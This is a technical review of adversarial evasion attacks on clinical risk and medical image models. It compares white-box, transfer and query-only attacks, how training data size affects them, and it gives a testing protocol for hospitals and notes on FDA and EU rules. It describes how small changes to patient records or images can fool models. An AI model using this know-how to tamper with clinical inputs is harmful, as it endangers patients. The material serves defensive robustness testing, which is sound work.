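Noise in the weights affects white-box and transfer attacks in opposite ways. Take a model with 30 inputs, each with a true weight of 0.15, and a surrogate trained on a separate sample of the same size. The attacker can move every input by 0.2. Under the same assumptions, these are the average shifts in the target's logit:

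| Patients in each training set | White-box attack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.30 | 0.45 |
| 2,000 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 20,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With 200 training patients, the white-box attack is stronger than with 20,000, because chance makes many of the target's weights too large and the attacker can also exploit these errors. The surrogate has different errors, so the two models agree on the sign of only 62% of the weights, and the transfer attack achieves about a third of the white-box shift. With 20,000 patients, the transfer attack works as well as the white-box attack.

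If a hospital trained a model on few patients and tested it only with transfer attacks, it would therefore conclude that the model was fairly safe. But an attacker who had the model's parameters could fool it more easily than a model trained on more patients.

The figures for 200 patients are rough because such a sample would include only about 25 patients who deteriorated, fewer than one per input, and the approximation behind the standard error is unreliable with so few. A penalty on large weights would also shrink the noisy weights, which would reduce the white-box advantage. Neural networks have no equally simple formula, and two networks trained on the same patients can have different gradients just because they started from different random weights.

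### Surrogates trained on other patients' images

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, used real medical images to measure the effect of training the surrogate and target on separate data. They used retinal photographs showing diabetic eye disease, chest X-rays with 14 kinds of finding, and microscope images of lymph nodes, some of which contained cancer. They split the training images of each type by patient into two halves, each with about 39,000 retinal photographs, 43,000 X-rays or 147,000 microscope images. They trained the target on one half and the surrogate on the same half, the other half, or 50% of the other half.

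The attacks were the fast gradient sign method and PGD, with a budget of 0.02 on a brightness scale from −1 to 1. The attacker couldn't query the target. The table shows the target's AUC, averaged over both attacks and two network architectures, when the surrogate had the same architecture as the target:

| Surrogate's training images | Retina | Chest | Lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
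| Same as the target's | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Other patients, same number | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Other patients, half as many | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The gradients of surrogates trained on other patients pointed partly in the same direction as the target's. When the researchers shuffled a surrogate's changes among the pixels, keeping their size but randomizing their direction, the shuffled changes barely affected the target's AUC. The unshuffled attacks were still weaker in all three cases than attacks from surrogates trained on the target's own images, even though both halves of the data came from the same source. Transfer tests that train both models on the same data, as most earlier tests on medical images did, therefore overstate what an outsider with data from different patients could achieve.

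Halving the surrogate's data had a less consistent effect. It made the attack much weaker on retinal images and slightly weaker on chest X-rays, but slightly stronger on lymph nodes. The lymph node surrogate still had almost 74,000 images, which may have been enough.

A surrogate trained on the target's own training images but with a different architecture also produced weaker attacks, which left AUCs of 0.55, 0.64 and 0.71. For the X-rays and lymph nodes, changing the architecture weakened the attacks more than using other patients' images did.

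Bortsova and colleagues also trained targets on a tenth of their usual data, or about 3,900 retinal images, 4,000 X-rays and 14,900 lymph node images. They attacked these using surrogates trained on the full other half. Some of the networks started from random weights, while others had first learned to classify ordinary photographs from ImageNet, which is a common way to cope with a shortage of medical images. In each case, the target and surrogate had the same architecture and the same kind of start:

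| Small target | Retina | Chest | Lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, no attack | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Random start, under attack | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| ImageNet start, no attack | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet start, under attack | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

The attacks had almost no effect on the small, randomly initialized targets. This isn't very reassuring for retinal images, since that model had learned little and an AUC of 0.61 is not far above guessing. The lymph node result is more convincing, because that model was reasonably good before the attack and its AUC fell by only 0.03.

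This fits the logistic calculation, in which a target trained on a small data set makes errors that a surrogate can't predict. As in that calculation, an attack's failure to transfer doesn't mean that the target is robust. The study didn't test attacks using the gradients of the targets trained on small data sets, and those attacks might have worked very well.

The retinal model pretrained on ImageNet had an equally small medical training set, but its AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.13. Its surrogate was also pretrained on ImageNet's huge collection of photographs, and the two models probably kept many of the same features. When a model builds on a public one, the number of patients in its training set is therefore a poor guide to how well attacks transfer.

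Bortsova and colleagues conclude that, other things being equal, systems trained on private data are less vulnerable to outsiders. That is reasonable for attackers who can't query the model, but private training data do little to stop someone who can send the model thousands of inputs, and nothing to stop someone who has its parameters.

### Cutting the attacker's share of the data

An attacker who can query the target can use its predictions as training labels, but still needs inputs to send. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2021) tested how the attack weakens when the attacker has fewer inputs. They mainly studied nine defences, but also attacked an ordinary network trained on 50,000 small colour photographs, which had 92.8% accuracy.

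The attacker had 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 1% of those photographs and used them to train a surrogate by Papernot and colleagues' method. The attacker then computed altered images on the surrogate, with a budget of 0.05 on a scale one unit wide, and tried them on the target. The strongest attack was the momentum iterative method, which takes repeated gradient steps and keeps part of the direction of earlier steps.

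These success rates come from the detailed results in the 2020 version of *Beware the Black-Box*. The test images seem to have been ones that the target had classified correctly:

| Attacker's share | Photographs | Momentum iterative method | Fast gradient sign method | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 20.7% | 24.9% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 12,500 | 40.3% | 44.9% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 25,000 | 57.4% | 57.7% | 1.3% |
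| 75% | 37,500 | 60.8% | 57.5% | 1.1% |
| 100% | 50,000 | 74.1% | 66.6% | 1.4% |

Reducing the attacker's data by 99% cut the success rate of the strongest attack by about 72%, so even 500 photographs were enough for some attacks to succeed. Carlini and Wagner's attack almost never transferred, however much data the attacker had, probably because the smallest change that fools a surrogate is usually too small to cross the target's decision boundary.

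The experiment varies the number of queries along with the amount of data, because Papernot and colleagues' method doubles the attacker's image set in every round. An attacker who starts with 1% of the photographs also sends the target about 1% as many queries. A fairer test of the effect of data would have given the attacker with 500 photographs as many queries as the others, perhaps by running more rounds.

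Being able to query the target made up for having fewer photographs. With the momentum iterative method, an attacker who had all 50,000 photographs and their original labels, but no access to the target, succeeded on 61.6% of images. An attacker who had 75% of the photographs and could query the target did about as well.

How much data an attacker needs also depends on the task. On greyscale pictures of clothing, an attacker with 1% of the training data (600 pictures) fooled the target 71% of the time using the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.1. Both image collections have ten classes and neither is medical, so the percentages don't carry over to a risk score. If a logistic score reports exact probabilities, an attacker needs no patient data, because they can work out the weights by querying it with made-up records.

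### Why different data sets can't isolate size

The two models in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* that seem best suited to showing the effect of training set size are logistic regressions, one trained on 455 records from a public data set and the other on 57,839 records from a hospital database. Because they also differ in their fields, units, outcomes and perturbation budgets, a difference between them can't be attributed to size alone.

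Data set size can also unintentionally change how strongly training penalizes large weights. Both regressions used the default penalty in scikit-learn, a software library, which sums the loss over all patients but applies the penalty only once. Relative to the average loss per patient, the penalty was therefore 127 times as heavy for the small data set as for the large one. A heavier penalty shrinks the weights, which also shrinks the gradients.

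Even a comparison of many models can confound training set size with model size. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attack success rate fell by about 3.2 percentage points with each tenfold increase in data, and by 13.4 points with each tenfold increase in model size. But models trained on more data also tended to be larger (correlation 0.59), so some of the apparent benefit of data may come from model size.

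How developers selected the data also mattered. SigLIP models had about 155 times as much training data as DINOv2 models, whose developers had curated their images carefully. The best DINOv2 model had the lowest attack success rate, at 10.3%, and the best SigLIP models only came close to matching it. Comparing models with the same architecture is more informative, and among such CLIP models, those trained on more data were almost always harder to fool.

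We also learn little about gradients from these attacks. They were visible changes, such as noise, geometric patterns and artistic styles, that Zimmerli and colleagues designed without using the models' gradients. A model can perform well despite such changes and still fail when an attacker computes a change specifically for it.

To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need to draw random subsets of different sizes from one group of patients and train the same type of model on each. They would need to keep the input fields, units, attack budget and test patients the same, but choose the regularization penalty separately for each size. They would also need several subsets per size, because at 200 patients, which patients are drawn can matter as much as the subset's size. Attacking every model both with its own gradients and with label-only queries would show whether any apparent gain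 in robustness was only gradient masking.

Very few studies of this kind seem to exist for clinical models, even from 2025 and 2026. Bortsova and colleagues' experiments with small targets come closest, but they cover only images, two training set sizes and transfer attacks. *Learning from the Good Ones* (2025) varies the amount of patient data used to train detectors that flag altered inputs, not the amount used to train the model under attack. One detector still caught every attack after a 75% cut in its training data. The remaining data came from patients whose records were hardest to attack, so the result reflects the choice of patients as well as their number.

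## Testing a medical model with both kinds of attack

A hospital with its own model and patient data can measure how easily small changes to the inputs cause the model to make wrong predictions, and whether more training data would make this harder. Both measurements require running gradient-based and query-only attacks on the same patients under the same rules.

### Who attacks, and what they can change

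The tester first has to decide who the attacker is. An insurer that wants fewer patients flagged for close monitoring gains only when a high-risk patient loses the flag, so the test should use patients the model correctly flags. A patient who wants a bed needs the opposite error, so the test should use patients the model correctly leaves unflagged. The tester should report a separate success rate for each group, because most hospital patients don't deteriorate and a combined rate would mostly measure how easily an attacker can cause false alarms.

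For every field, the tester then records whether the attacker can change it, by how much, and which other fields must change with it. An earlier version of *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), keeps fixed fields unchanged by setting their part of each gradient step to zero. Query-only attacks must also leave these fields unchanged. HopSkipJump, for example, starts from a record in the wrong class, often another patient's. The tester should copy the original patient's age and other fixed fields into that record, then check that the model still puts it in the wrong class.

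The attacks should run on the whole system, from the raw record to the flag on the screen, including any steps that round values or fill in missing ones.

### Two baselines

The simplest baseline is an attack that leaves every record unchanged. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) calls this the identity attack and includes it for comparison. It should cause no errors on patients whom the model classifies correctly. If it does, the test software is probably altering the records, for example by standardising them twice.

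The other baseline makes random changes of the permitted size. It shows how often ordinary noise would change the model's answer, and whether an attack is better than guessing. For a fair comparison, the baseline should get about as many tries as the attack. If a gradient attack takes 100 steps from each of 20 starting points, the baseline should try about 2,000 randomly changed records per patient.

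In *TabAttackBench*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) compared five gradient-based attacks with random noise on eleven tabular data sets. Carlini and Wagner's attack sometimes barely beat the noise. Without that baseline, the same results might have looked like evidence that the models were robust. The paper concludes that the attack's success depends heavily on the data and the model. But the attack ran for only ten gradient steps for each value of its penalty constant, so it may have stopped too early.

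### Running the gradient attack

Auto-PGD with 100 steps and several random starts, adapted to keep records valid, is a reasonable choice for a neural network or a logistic model. The tester should run it once with the cross-entropy loss and once with the logit, measured from the hospital's threshold. If the attack finds many more errors with the logit, the model is probably saturated.

A tester can check whether an attack has had enough steps by running it for longer. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* did this for VIME, one of the networks that predict death in intensive care. VIME's robust accuracy fell from 52.9% with 5 gradient steps to 50.3% with 10, 48.3% with 20 and 47.7% with 100. Most of the drop came by step 20, and a tester who stopped at 5 would have overestimated robustness by about five percentage points.

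A curve that stays flat from the start is harder to interpret, because the attack may have found every error quickly or may not be working at all. Testing the attack on a case with a known answer can help distinguish the two. For a logistic model, the smallest budget that changes the class is the distance from the threshold in logits, divided by the sum of the absolute weights of the changeable fields. For the toy patient, this is about 0.147, so attack code that fails with a budget of 0.15, or succeeds with 0.14, contains a mistake.

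### Running the query-only attacks

The test should include a score-based attack, such as random search on individual fields, and a label-only attack, such as HopSkipJump, because rounded or saturated scores can stop a score-based attack without affecting a label-only one. HopSkipJump minimises the distance from the original record but does not keep it within a fixed budget, so the tester should count a final record as a success only if it is valid and within the budget.

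Any result also needs a query limit, such as 60 for a clinician who types records into a form and 10,000 for an organisation with automated access. The tester can run the attack once with the higher limit and note how many queries it took before the model misclassified each patient's record. These counts also give the success rate at every lower limit, although an attack designed for 60 queries might do better at that limit.

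For a tree ensemble, testers use these attacks instead of the gradient attack. A tester who has the ensemble itself can use its split thresholds to choose which changes to try.

### Counting a patient if any attack succeeds

Suppose a hospital tests a model by attacking its predictions for 150 correctly classified patients. Auto-PGD fools the model on 9 of them, random search on 7 and HopSkipJump on 5. These groups overlap, and 12 different patients are vulnerable to at least one attack. The combined success rate is therefore 12/150, or 8%, although no single attack exceeded 6%.

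AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed for image classifiers, counts successes in the same way. It consists of four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss
- Auto-PGD with a loss based on the ratio of differences between logits
- FAB, a gradient-based attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error
- the query-only Square Attack, with 5,000 queries

Each gradient attack takes 100 steps per run. The user doesn't have to choose any settings, which removes one common source of weak tests.

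Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks whose developers had tried to make them robust. It found a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for all but one, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases. These are the robust accuracies of four of the networks, which classify small photographs, listed by developer:

| Developers | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, logit ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four combined | Developers' own figure |
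|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Pang and colleagues | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Wang and Zhang | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% | 58.6% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

All three gradient attacks gave similar results on Madry and colleagues' network and beat the Square Attack, which uses only queries, as expected when gradients are informative. A tester who used only the cross-entropy loss on Pang and colleagues' network would have reported 89% for a model with no robustness. The Square Attack did best on Xiao and colleagues' network, which means the gradient attacks were not working properly. It was also the strongest of the four attacks, or tied for strongest, on all nine networks that read handwritten digits. A query-only attack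 therefore belongs in the test even when the attacker has the parameters.

AutoAttack needs changes before it can test a clinical risk score. Its version of the logit-ratio loss uses four logits, so a yes/no model needs the plain logit instead. AutoAttack also doesn't account for which fields are fixed or which combinations of values are possible. For records with these constraints, a better starting point is to combine CAPGD and MOEVA, the gradient and search attacks from *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, with a label-only attack.

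In *Less is more*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues removed parts of AutoAttack in tests on four robust models and found that shorter sequences of attacks often did about as well with much less computation. That saving matters for large image networks, but a model with 30 fields usually runs so fast that leaving out an attack saves little. The results above also show how much vulnerability can go undetected without one of the attacks. Croce and Hein themselves recommend AutoAttack only as a "minimal test" for new defences.

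### Reading the pattern of results

The differences between attacks help show whether the test itself worked:

| Result | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient attack finds the most errors, query-only attacks find fewer and random changes find almost none | The gradients are informative and the test is probably working | Report each attack and the combined rate |
| A query-only attack finds more errors than the gradient attack | The gradient attack has poor settings or the model masks its gradients | Change the loss and step size, and allow for any rounding, then repeat |
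| The label-only attack succeeds where the score-based attack fails | The software rounds the score, or the model is saturated | Use larger changes or the unrounded logit |
| The gradient attack succeeds and query-only attacks fail | The query limit is too low, or having the parameters really helps | Raise the limit and see whether the gap closes |
| Random changes do almost as well as the gradient attack | Many patients are close to the threshold, a few fields dominate, or the gradient attack is weak | Check the patients' logits, then the attack's settings |
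| Success falls when the budget grows | The attack gets lost in the larger search space | Add steps, and start from the records that worked at the smaller budget |
| Both kinds fail within the budget but succeed with an unlimited one | The model may be robust at this budget, or the budget may rule out changes that matter | Check whether yes/no fields could change at all |
| Both kinds fail even with an unlimited budget and no validity rules | The test is broken | Fix it before reporting any figure |

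When both kinds of attack fail within the budget, the failure is evidence of robustness only to the extent that the attacks were strong. Proof requires a calculation that covers every permitted change, which is easy for a logistic model with simple limits on each field but much harder for a neural network. Croce and Hein mention a digit-recognition network whose developers had proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack lowered its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true figure lies between the two. Clinical models rarely come with such a proof, and without one the attacks give only an upper limit on robust accuracy.

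### How much a small test can show

The 8% success rate came from only 150 patients, and another 150 would probably give a different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For a success rate p among n patients, its 95% limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 12 successes in 150 patients, the interval runs from about 4.6% to 13.5%, so the result is compatible with a model that is vulnerable for one patient in 20 or for one in 8. Narrowing the interval to about two percentage points on either side would take about 700 patients.

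A model may still be vulnerable even if no attack succeeds in testing. If 0 of 150 attacks succeed, the upper limit on the true success rate is 2.5%. TabAttackBench's only medical data set, on breast cancer, has 114 test records, of which the most accurate networks classified 111 correctly. Even if every attack had failed on all 111, the upper limit would be 3.3%.

Rare outcomes make the problem worse. If 8.6% of intensive-care patients die, a random sample of 150 contains about 13 deaths. If an attack succeeds on one of those 13, its success rate is 7.7%, with a confidence interval from 1.4% to 33%. A tester who cares about missed deaths should select more patients who died and report the results for them separately.

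The interval accounts only for random variation in which patients were sampled. It is valid only if the patients are independent, so several stays by one person shouldn't count as several patients. It also doesn't account for attacks that the tester didn't try, and a stronger attack could raise the success rate above 13.5% on the same 150 patients.

### Testing whether more training data helps

A hospital with 40,000 training patients could test the effect of data size by shuffling the patients into a random order and training models on the first 500, 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000. Each set contains all the smaller ones, so moving to a larger set only adds patients. The hospital would do this for five different orders. For a neural network, it would also train each model from three random starting points, which makes 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 models. Ordinary logistic regression reaches the same weights from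 any starting point, so 20 models are enough.

Everything else stays the same except the penalty on large weights, which the hospital chooses separately for each training set. Standardising each training set separately can accidentally change the attack budget. If the standard deviation of lactate is 1.5 mmol/L in one training set and 2.5 mmol/L in another, a budget of 0.2 standard deviations allows a change of 0.3 mmol/L in the first and 0.5 mmol/L in the second. The hospital should therefore calculate the averages and standard deviations once, from all 40,000 patients, and use them for every model.

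The models will classify different test patients correctly, so their attack success rates will have different denominators. One solution is to calculate the success rate only for patients every model gets right, and also report robust accuracy for all test patients. The patients every model gets right are probably easier to classify than average, so attacks on them will tend to succeed less often.

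If the gradient attack succeeds less often, that suggests real robustness only if the label-only attack also succeeds less often. The hospital can also transfer attacks between models trained on different orders. If transferred attacks succeed more often while white-box attacks don't, the models' gradients are becoming more alike, which makes a surrogate more useful to an attacker.

The five orders give a rough idea of whether a trend is due to chance. If data size had no effect, each order would be about equally likely to show a rise or a fall in the success rate between 500 and 32,000 patients, and all five would show a fall only about 3% of the time (1 in 32). This calculation assumes the orders are independent, but any two sets of 32,000 from the same 40,000 patients share at least 24,000 of them. The results at the largest size will therefore look more consistent than they would with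 entirely new patients.

Most published tests don't measure this variation. He and colleagues used the same random seed, 42, to divide the data, train the models and run the attacks. Anyone can reproduce their results, but the results don't show how much a different split of the 569 breast cancer records would have changed them.

### Measuring how noticeable a change is

A successful attack matters less if anyone reading the record would spot it. He and colleagues use four measures of how noticeable the changes are: proximity, sparsity, sensitivity and deviation. Proximity is the straight-line distance between the original and altered records. Sparsity is the share of fields that changed, so a lower value is better for the attacker. Sensitivity adds up the changes in the numerical fields, each divided by that field's standard deviation. Deviation uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts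 for how fields normally vary together.

Two altered versions of the toy patient's record show how the measures can disagree. One lowers lactate and creatinine by 0.2 each, and the other lowers only lactate, by 0.25. Both remove the high-risk flag. Suppose that lactate and creatinine have a correlation of 0.6 across patients and that neither is related to age:

| Measure | Lactate and creatinine lowered | Only lactate lowered |
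|---|---|---|
| Proximity | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Sparsity | 67% | 33% |
| Sensitivity | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the original | 0.22 | 0.31 |

The change to lactate alone looks smaller by three of the four measures. It looks larger by the fourth because lactate usually falls together with creatinine. A clinician would not notice either change.

He and colleagues measure deviation as the share of altered records whose Mahalanobis distance exceeds a cut-off. Their formulas measure that distance from the average patient in one place and from the original record in another. The choice matters in a hospital because a very ill patient's unaltered record can already be far from the average. Distance from the original record is better for judging the attack, though distance from the average is closer to what a system that screens for unusual records would measure.

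They also combine the four measures into one score, their harmonic mean, where lower values mean a less noticeable attack. The separate measures are more useful, because a harmonic mean depends heavily on its smallest value. If an attack scores 0.05 for proximity and the worst possible value of 1 for the other three, its combined score is 4 / (20 + 3), or 0.17. The attack would look hard to notice even though it changed every field and made every record an outlier.

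One finding by He et al. shows why none of these measures can replace validity rules. Against neural networks, most of the attacks changed very few category values, but projected gradient descent (PGD) changed about half of them. He et al. attribute this to PGD's projection step, but its random start is a more likely cause. The data store each category as a set of zeros and ones, and a random start moves every value up or down. About half of these moves go outside the range from 0 to 1, and clipping undoes them. The rest leave values such as 0.1, which don't correspond to any category.

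The random start also makes changes larger than necessary. On one network for the breast cancer data, PGD moved records an average distance of 2.11, compared with 0.34 for the same kind of attack without a random start. A tester can shrink the changes by moving each successful adversarial record back towards the original, one field at a time, as long as the model still misclassifies it.

### Lessons from chest X-rays

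Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, reviewed 16 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on chest X-ray models. Every study used a single chest X-ray data set, nine tested only one network architecture, and only five considered an attacker without full access to the model. Fourteen used potentially strong attacks, but with very few steps and small budgets. Ghamizi and colleagues make several recommendations:

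- State a precise and realistic attacker.
- Say what data the target and any surrogate learned from, and how the two are related.
- Choose a measure of success that fits the diagnostic task.
- Work out which errors are most dangerous, and attack those.
- Include models with strong defences, and test them with strong attacks and larger budgets.

The study's own measure of success allows for X-rays that show several diseases. It compares the model's k most likely diseases with the top k true labels and calculates the share that match. The choice of k changed which model looked best. Under white-box attack, the model trained on the NIH collection scored highest for k = 1, with 13.8% against 8.3% for a model trained on PadChest. For k = 3, the PadChest model led by 34.9% to 21.4%. However, an X-ray with only one disease has no second or third true label, so for k = 3 the measure has to include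 diseases that the patient doesn't have.

They also tried to measure how dangerous the model's mistakes could be. Their targeted attack pushes the model towards diseases that rarely occur together with the one it originally predicted, on the assumption that such mistakes do more harm. The attack lowered the NIH model's score for k = 1 from 13.8% to 2.7%. The equivalent for a hospital risk score is simpler and requires separate results for missed deteriorations and false alarms.

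The study's ranking of models is less sound than its advice. Some of the results suggest that the white-box attack, PGD with 25 steps, was too weak. On four of the six models in the main comparison, at least one attack transferred from another model did more damage than the attack using the model's own gradients. The model trained on all the collections scored 4.8% under white-box attack and as little as 2.3% under transfer. In another test, the score for k = 1 rose from 3.8% to 8.1% when the budget grew from 0.5/255 to 4/255, which Ghamizi and colleagues attribute to too few steps. Their tables also give no scores for unaltered images, so it's unclear how many of the errors the attacks caused.

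### Are white-box tests realistic?

Ghamizi et al. consider it unrealistic for an attacker to have access to a particular hospital's model and data. He et al., who used only white-box attacks, also write that full knowledge of a model is "often unrealistic" in practice. If they are right, a high white-box success rate may lead a hospital to spend money on a threat it will never face.

A model's parameters don't reliably stay secret, since developers may publish them and outsiders may steal or reconstruct them. A criminal who steals a copy can test altered inputs offline, with no query limit and no log for the hospital to inspect. Retraining the model on the same or similar patients may not protect the hospital, because attacks on the old model may still work on the new one.

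The best possible white-box attack sets an upper limit on what weaker attackers can do, which is partly why He et al. chose white-box tests. A tester may not find that attack, so the result is more believable when they also run query-only attacks and count every success.

A white-box attacker would still have to obtain the model's parameters, alter the records and have a motive, so a success rate of 40% doesn't mean that an attack is likely or that 40% of patients are in danger. White-box results are better for judging whether the model itself is robust, while query-only results, at limits such as 60 and 10,000 queries, are better for judging what staff or outside organisations could do now. A hospital needs both results to decide whether to change the model or restrict access to it.

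Many hospitals can run only query-based attacks themselves because their vendor holds the model's parameters. Any errors they find this way are real. If they find none, they still need the vendor to run a white-box test before they can call the model robust.

### What regulators ask for

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues write in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* that clinical validation and regulators rarely require adversarial testing. The main American and European documents mention evasion attacks but don't set a perturbation budget, a query limit or a pass mark.

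In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices. The 67-page document covers a product's whole life (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), it recommends what companies should include when they apply to market a device, and how they should design and maintain it. The draft's cybersecurity section lists model evasion, data poisoning and model theft among the threats to AI devices. FDA guidance is not binding, even in its final form.

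FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version of the 2025 draft on the "B-list", below the topics the agency most wanted to finish. Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that AI guidance is among the priorities for fiscal year 2027. The 2025 draft is therefore probably still the best indication of what the agency expects.

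Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which will be binding, requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err. The article refers to "unauthorised third parties", so it's less clear how it applies to a clinician who is allowed to enter data and enters false values.

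These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Parliament says the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in products under EU safety laws. The later date applies to most AI in medical devices.

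The rules for devices may change again before then. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, reports that AI-enabled medical devices remain high-risk under the amended Act. But in December 2025 the European Commission proposed making the EU's medical device rules the primary framework for these devices, which could change how Article 15 applies.

The current edition of NIST's voluntary taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, dates from March 2025. It defines the kinds of attack and levels of access but does not prescribe a test. It advises developers to evaluate defences against strong attacks adapted to those defences.
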